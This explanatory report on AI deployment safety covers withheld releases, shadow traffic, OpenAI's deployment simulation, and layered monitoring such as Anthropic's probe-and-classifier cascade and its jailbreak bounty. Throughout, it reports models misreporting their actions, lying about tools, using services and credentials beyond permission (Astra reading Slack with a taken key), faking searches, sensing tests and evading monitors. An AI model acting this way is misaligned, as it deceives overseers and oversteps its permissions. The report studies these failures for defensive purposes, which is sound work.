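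Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement. It states in the system card, which reports the model's tests, that the restriction was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic still rated those risks as low, but it was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done before. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

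Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. Vetted partners got a separate version, Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals.

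So the restriction provided time, which is all Anthropic had expected of it. The company wrote in April that similar capabilities would soon spread to other developers, some of them less careful. The partners used the time to look for flaws, although any flaw they found still had to be repaired and the repair installed on everyone's computers. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether nine weeks was long enough to prepare the safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that the general release came just over a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has a reason to find its safeguards sufficient.

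A company can also be too cautious. *Claude Mythos*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it was unsure what the model might do, and GPT-2 proved harmless. The evidence about Mythos was far more specific, since software companies had real flaws to repair.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

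OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

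*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a fuller account in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra gave misleading accounts in internal tests of what it had and had not done during a task. It also used outside tools and services that were not part of the task, without asking permission. Detection and repair are harder when an agent misreports its actions, because an engineer investigating an incident needs to know what the agent did.

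OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Skipping a version therefore did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. The episode is good evidence that pre-release tests can find a serious fault and that a company will sometimes act on the results. It is weaker evidence that the threshold was right, because outsiders cannot check a threshold without knowing what it was.

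A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after its agents compromised another company's systems during an evaluation.

#### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Rollback works on a hosted system because every request goes to the operator's servers, where the operator decides which version answers. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run a complete copy on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, publish a safer version or ban accounts, but the old copies go on working. Their users can also leave out any classifier that came with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

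The developer cannot limit the harm here by responding faster, because it has no logs in which to detect misuse and the time to mitigate has no upper limit. It can only reduce how often misuse succeeds and how much harm each success does, and it has to do both before publication.

In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model with published weights to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes one reason the chief executive gave for the delay: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Stolen weights can't be pulled back either, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra's weights during development.

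Permanence also has advantages. People who run their own copy of a model do not have to let an operator read their conversations, and nobody can change that copy without their consent.

### The reply: lost usefulness and missed faults

People who favour rapid response answer that prevention also does harm, though the harm is harder to measure. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks may be very secure, but its users will be tempted to switch to one that completes 60%, and CaMeL can't protect them once they do. Constant requests for approval also fail to protect users, because people stop reading them. A security team that cannot use a model like Mythos will keep missing flaws that a criminal with a comparable model might find.

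They also doubt that tests before release can supply the evidence the other side demands. OpenAI's formal evaluations missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and Anthropic's benchmarks missed the server faults that degraded Claude. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the model scored so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure it, so the company relied on trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models can do, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

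Withholding a model can even reduce the evidence available. Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses in the classifiers that guard against misuse, but because so few people had access to Mythos Preview, it planned to run that programme on its generally available models. It also planned to launch new safeguards with a less dangerous model first and refine them there, which is cautious but assumes that safeguards improve through use.

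Supporters of withholding can reply that release need not be all or nothing. Anthropic gave access first to its own staff, then to about 50 organisations, then to about 200, and then to the public. This resembles a canary release, except that the early users are chosen for trustworthiness rather than at random. Staged release can reveal faults that appear in ordinary work, but it reveals much less about misuse, because banks and software companies are unlikely to attack the model as a criminal would.

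### How operators combine the approaches

The large operators restrict, withhold and monitor at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes all three. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

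For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards, which include classifiers, monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically, and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. OpenAI warned customers that the system would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

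Developers combine restriction, withholding and monitoring differently depending on the model and the time. In April, Anthropic held a model back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on. Every combination includes monitoring, but OpenAI does not consider it a substitute for good training, which it calls the primary way to prevent misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to.

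### Where the two sides disagree

Evidence can help resolve much of the remaining dispute, including whether shadow traffic predicts how a new version will behave once people are using it. If copied requests expose most of the faults, an operator can learn from realistic use without putting anyone at risk, which weakens the argument that a system must be released to find its faults. Otherwise, the operator has to choose between releasing with less evidence and waiting longer.

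Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the failure. It is unclear how often monitors detect a new kind of attack, as opposed to a variation on a known one. When they miss an attack, the operator has to wait for a complaint or a researcher's report.

The case for prevention also depends on whether a fix stops more than the attack that prompted it. If attackers can get around each fix just by slightly rewording the attack, permanent restrictions look more worthwhile than fast repairs.

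The two sides also make different assumptions about how fast an operator can reverse a bad release. A rollback that takes hours may be fast enough for a chatbot that has become too flattering, but not for an agent that is deleting files. Even an instant rollback cannot undo some effects, such as emails sent, false memories stored and secrets copied. The more harm a rollback cannot undo, the stronger the case for withholding a system until better evidence exists.

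Finally, a limit on an agent's permissions can work without anyone reading a conversation, whereas a monitor has to examine the activity of many people who have done nothing wrong. Some of them will lose privacy, and others will have legitimate work interrupted. An operator has to weigh these harms against the attacks the monitor catches.

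## Can shadow traffic show how a release will behave?

Copies of real requests test a new version on what people actually ask, which invented test questions cannot do. They give an operator good evidence about common faults and false alarms before anyone uses the new version. But they don't reliably show how well a system resists attackers, and a shadow run of practical size cannot rule out a very rare failure.

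Engineers usually do the shadow run late in testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, puts it after offline tests, stress tests and replays, and before a canary release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses in medical software, so that a hospital can count errors and see unexpected kinds of questions without risk to patients.

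### How a shadow run is built

The operator first has to copy requests without disturbing them. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to various language models, has a built-in feature for this. According to LiteLLM's *A/B Testing*, the program sends each request to the primary model and a copy to a "silent" model in the background. The silent model's answer goes only to the logs, and the user does not wait for it. LiteLLM marks every copied call so engineers can tell it from a real one.

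Copying traffic to a shadow version is harder when the model can use tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking. If the live and shadow versions can both reach the hotel's website, the hotel gets two requests, and a shadow version that misunderstands the user may cancel the wrong booking. The operator therefore has to prevent the shadow from changing anything outside the test. It can let the shadow read but not write, replay the results that the live agent received, or have another program imitate the tools. All of these make the test less realistic. With replay, for example, there is no recorded result to return if the shadow opens a file that the live agent never opened.

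Shadow traffic also can't show how a new version would conduct a whole conversation. The user sees and answers only the live model's reply, so the next copied request contains the live model's words. The shadow version therefore writes only single replies within conversations conducted by the live model. If a new version tends to mislead users gradually over twenty turns, the shadow run will contain no conversation in which it did so.

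The operator stores the two replies as a pair, along with a record of what produced them. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a deployed model depends on, such as search indexes and data transformations, so that engineers can restore all of it together. Engineers can also use this record to tell which configuration a shadow result applies to.

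Nobody can read millions of pairs of answers, so people or another model grade a random sample. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a judge model that compares the two answers without being told which system wrote each one. The preferred answer may still be poor, so the judge can also grade each answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria.

LiteLLM ran a shadow test on its own traffic, using a router that picks a model for each request. The router's answer matched or beat the current model's in 88.1% of 143 comparisons, and the judging cost only $1.55. With a sample this small, chance could move the percentage by about five points in either direction. A fault affecting 1% of replies would have had a 24% chance of not appearing in the sample.

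Finally, the operator needs a promotion rule that states which results will allow the new version to move to a canary release. The operator should write the rule before seeing any results, because a team that wants to launch can usually find a reason to excuse a bad number. LiteLLM similarly advises settling the grading criteria and labels before a comparison. In the hypothetical case of the update that forgot a user's nut allergy, the rule might have required the new version to do as well as the old one in long conversations.

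### Reading the disagreements between two detectors

A classifier takes no actions and needs no tools, so it is easy to test in shadow. An operator can run a new jailbreak detector beside the old one on the same traffic and have reviewers read the exchanges where the two disagree.

Suppose the detectors examine a million exchanges. Both flag the same 350, the old one alone flags another 250, and the new one alone flags another 150. Reviewers read all 750 and find real attacks in each group:

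| Flagged by | Exchanges | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 350 | 48 |
| Old detector only | 250 | 12 |
| New detector only | 150 | 32 |

The old detector missed the 32 attacks in the last row. Reviewers found them by reading 150 exchanges, whereas a random sample of 150 from the million would probably have contained none. The 12 attacks that only the old detector caught would get through if the operator replaced it with the new one. Most of the disagreements are false alarms by one detector or the other, which is why LiteLLM advises reporting disagreement separately from correctness.

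The same counts give a rough estimate of how many attacks both detectors missed. The new detector caught 48 of the 60 attacks that the old one caught, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all attacks, and it found 80, there were about 100 in total. The two detectors found 92 between them, so both missed about eight.

This estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, which may happen if they learned from the same examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that different detectors gave to jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifier models agreed more closely than they would if their errors were unrelated. A classifier model agreed less closely with a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, than with another classifier model.

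Disagreements between a classifier and a probe are likely to reveal more than disagreements between two classifiers. If both detectors miss an attack, they won't disagree, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### Anthropic's shadow run of a jailbreak classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also report a shadow run of a new classifier meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. A first stage examined all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a second stage that uses more compute. Anthropic needed that figure to know what the system would cost to run.

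The team compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the previous generation in 2025. The two figures come from different traffic, so the sevenfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. The team's own build of the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests in its first week of live service. Compared with that figure, the reduction would be about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run.

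A shadow run measures false alarms well because it uses the traffic that the classifier will face. Even if every flag was a mistake, the classifier would have wrongly stopped no more than 0.05% of requests. Public conversations are less reliable for estimating this rate. The team had set two earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In live service, one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%.

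The flag rate is much weaker evidence of robustness. It leaves out the attacks a classifier misses, and a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. Attackers also can't adapt to the new classifier while it runs in shadow, because they never see its output. If it flags a jailbreak, the attacker still gets the live system's answer and has no reason to try different wording. Once the new classifier is live, attackers who are refused have a reason to try again. Anthropic therefore measured robustness separately, by paying people to attack the system.

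A shadow classifier also doesn't block anything, so the run cannot show whether blocking works. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier is.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of deployment simulation, which uses stored conversations instead of live ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

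1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

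The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat. The 20 categories of misbehaviour include harmful content, such as praise for extremists, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

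The team preregistered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. It filed the first set on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a final set on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing the simulation with. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the results below include them.

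#### Forecasting the direction of change

An operator deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in seven.

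These 13 cases all concern harmful content and cover three releases. Only four come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, and the others are retrospective. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content, where they recorded no failures by either model and so predicted no change. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content from GPT-5.2, which rose by two-thirds instead of falling by a third as predicted. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older tests nine times, so the simulation did better only on large changes.

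#### Forecasting the rate

The simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast at 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. The table gives five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, chosen to show the range, as rates per 100,000 replies.

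| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which an operator would want to know about before release. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation suggested that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

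The simplest alternative forecast is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows which they are until after the release.

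An operator can still treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate, but has to keep investigating even when the forecast is reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted increase is real or produced by the simulation.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A later search of that model's simulated replies showed that the method would have found the behaviour before release. This is one example of a fairly common behaviour, so it is little evidence of how well the search finds rarer ones.

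All these results depend on how well the graders detect misbehaviour. The same grader model marks the simulated and the real replies, so if it cannot recognise a kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it in both sets and the forecast will still look accurate. Grading some categories also depends on reading the model's reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning shows what the model is doing.

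#### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed since the operator stored them. Williams and colleagues separated these causes. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. They then measured the effect of the conversations by keeping the simulation the same and comparing GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to conversations from the previous model.

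Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't match the live product. With a perfect match, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the simulation used different software from the live service to generate replies. The team has since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the results may not hold when a new model lets people do things they could not do before. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This suggests using the most recent conversations, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

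OpenAI has had trouble repeating the test. It reported in July, in its system card for GPT-5.6, that it had replayed GPT-5.4 traffic before releasing GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation too much to score those forecasts fairly. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with the newer simulation, the median error was again a factor of 1.5.

Outside researchers cannot access private conversations, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error across three releases was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and is mostly short chats, so outsiders can use it to check a chatbot but will learn much less about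 an agent.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Restoring all of them to their original state is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live files and services could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the result. Williams and colleagues gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the agent repeats a command from the original task, the simulator can return the original result. It can also run some commands on the copied code and report what happens.

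The team tested the method on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw one real run and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test was demanding because the team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge. Still, the result shows only that this judge could not tell the difference. In similar tests with later models, the judge picked the simulated run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

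For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, than GPT-5.5 had shown. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use and found an increase of similar size. This helps confirm the prediction, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

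OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 tasks, and a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Despite its lower total, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An operator could hardly test for such behaviour by letting an unreleased model act on live systems.

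### Why replayed chats look less like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ordinary tests are easy to recognise because they often look like exams or ask for a file named something like "solution.py". A replayed conversation starts with something a real person typed, including any spelling mistakes and changes of subject.

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary test material as tests, depending on the test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations they mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

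The team also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. Explicit mentions of this appeared in 26.8% of runs in one set of tests for deceptive behaviour, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

Later results for coding agents have been less reassuring. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the difference, and OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative.

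Astra might have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

### What a clean sample shows about rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose a failure affects a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

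**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A team that finds no failures in *n* conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 100,000 conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled, this limit is 0.003%.

The limit can still allow many failures. If the imaginary operator with the forgetful update found no failures in the 5,000 shadow replies it graded, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 6,000 of its ten million conversations a day. Similarly, the monitor gave neither Astra nor Sol a flag at the highest severity level in 54,218 tasks. The true rate for either model could still be as high as about one in 18,000, even if the monitor would have recognised every case.

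If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the operator would need to sample 30 million conversations. Yet an operator with 10 million conversations a day would have about one such failure every day after release.

Measuring a rate takes more data than finding one example. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case of a behaviour that common on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. Comparing two versions also takes a lot of data. If the old version fails once in 10,000 replies and the new one fails twice as often, the operator would have to grade about 235,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance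 level.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic had a similar limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, finding none meant that no new kind was more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

Imperfect graders make these limits worse. If a grader detects only half of the failures, a clean result supports an upper limit of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case of a one-in-a-million failure, and people would have to review all of them.

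The formula also assumes that future conversations will resemble the sample, but stored conversations cannot contain jailbreaks invented later.

For failures that do occur in ordinary use, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and 90% of these failures occur in a risky 1% of conversations. A random million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, but a million drawn from the risky 1% would contain nine. The operator has to know which conversations are risky, however, and a new ability may cause failures in conversations that were harmless with the old model.

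## Can monitoring notice an attack nobody has described?

Attackers keep inventing methods after a model is released, so an operator has to look for new ones in live traffic. Monitoring works best when a new method produces a known kind of harm, because a classifier can recognise instructions for a weapon without recognising the trick that produced them. It works much worse when each exchange looks harmless and the harm appears only across many exchanges or outside the operator's system.

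### Layers that block and layers that discover

Large operators monitor in layers because closely examining every exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) would cost too much.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap automatic check | Every exchange, while the model is writing | Block the reply or send it for a closer check |
| Costlier model | Exchanges that the cheap check flags | Block the reply |
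| Analysis of logs | Stored exchanges, hours or days later | Discover new patterns |
| Comparison of accounts | Behaviour and technical details across many accounts | Discover linked accounts, which the operator can then ban |
| Human review | Cases that the other layers select | Confirm an attack and choose the response |
| Outside reports | What users, paid researchers and other companies have noticed | Discover attacks that the other layers missed |

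Only the two automatic checks at the top are fast enough to stop harm in the exchange they are examining. The other layers mostly protect later victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies, in one case going from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly search of the logs could have found that attack only after it was over.

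Anthropic also separates blocking from discovery when it monitors use of its models inside the company. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity afterwards, separately from blocking interventions such as isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action.

### A cheap probe in front of a costlier classifier

Constitutional Classifiers++, the weapons classifier that Anthropic ran in shadow, shows how the two blocking layers work together. The previous generation, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new system judges the reply together with the message that prompted it, in three steps:

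1. While Claude writes, a probe reads its activations, which are the numbers the model calculates on the way to choosing each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange appears. It averages the score over recent tokens, so one alarming word is not enough to set it off.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which the team made by retraining a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.
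3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the result is too high, it stops the reply.

The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to calculate the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The operator can therefore run the probe on all traffic, and can make it oversensitive because a mistaken flag at this stage leads only to a closer check.

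To train the probe, the team had labels for whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe to score these openings as harmful. The team instead gave the most weight to the passages that the probe already scored as most harmful. This avoids penalising the probe for a low score on a harmless opening, but penalises it heavily for a confident false alarm.

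A cascade can also miss attacks that its second-stage classifier would have caught, because that classifier examines only what the probe flags. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the classifier stops 95% of those, the whole system stops about 90%.

### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack this system and three earlier designs. Each participant looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced at least six answers that were half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table also shows how much computation each design uses, as a percentage of the previous generation's.

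| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability, and nobody found a method that got all eight answers at half the detail of an unprotected model.

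The participants were free to invent new methods, so this is direct evidence about attacks that nobody had described to the classifier. In a separate test with a similar result, Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attempts they had never used in training. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe working alone. But those people had been attacking other systems and had no chance to adapt to the probe.

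The reduction in computation is better established than the gain in robustness. If the final design were as easy to break as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The designs also did not all protect the same Claude model, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through.

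Paid testing can miss attacks too. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got eight detailed answers past the cascade of two classifiers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a subject) for that design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

According to Anthropic's 2025 figures, the previous generation added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the version in the table added about the same, the final design adds less than 1%. With so little extra computing, an operator could run similar monitors for other kinds of harm, but it would first have to describe each kind well enough to train a classifier.

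### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an operator handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its monitor catches nine of them and flags 5,000 exchanges in total, which is the 0.05% flag rate from Anthropic's shadow run. The share of flags that are real attacks is:

**9 ÷ 5,000 = 0.18%**

The other 4,991 flags are false alarms. The monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, which is very accurate by ordinary standards. But there are about a million harmless exchanges for every attack, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it.

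If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, 5,000 flags take 250 hours, a full day's work for more than 30 people. The reviewers would read about 555 false alarms for every attack, and after hundreds in a row, a tired reviewer may well dismiss a real attack.

Catching the tenth attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only to 0.2%. Removing false alarms helps much more. If a second check keeps 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, about eight attacks and 50 false alarms remain. About 14% of the flags are then real, and one person can read them all in three hours, but the system misses roughly one more attack. This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

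How much the false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with a flag. If it only blocks the reply, it refuses 4,991 harmless requests a day, but most of the people affected can rephrase or go elsewhere. If it bans every flagged account, it may cut off thousands of innocent customers to stop nine attackers. An operator can block on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence for a ban or a report to the police.

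The operator in this example would not know that it had missed an attack. If reviewers also read 10,000 unflagged exchanges chosen at random each day, they would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the missed one. At that rate they would find one about every three years.

### Searching the logs for unfamiliar patterns

A classifier needs a description or examples of the harm it should find. Anthropic's Clio, a 2024 system, groups conversations without either and lets analysts see what the groups contain. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, which are similar for summaries with similar meanings, and uses them to group the summaries. A model gives each group a title. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that are too small.

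Anthropic reported in 2024 that Clio had exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. In 2025 the company described a related method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can notice harm that builds up over many small steps. OpenAI had a similar aim when it searched simulated conversations for new misbehaviour and identified calculator hacking.

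Grouping works better for common patterns than for rare ones. If a group needs at least 1,000 conversations to appear, a spam campaign with 20,000 will stand out, but the 10 attacks in the previous example would end up in some larger group, perhaps one about chemistry homework. The summaries may also hide them, because a request disguised as homework may be summarized as homework.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, cites Clio's developers on this conflict between privacy and detail. The developers also warn that patterns from one AI system may not carry over to another with different abilities and users. An operator therefore cannot simply reuse a competitor's list of suspicious patterns.

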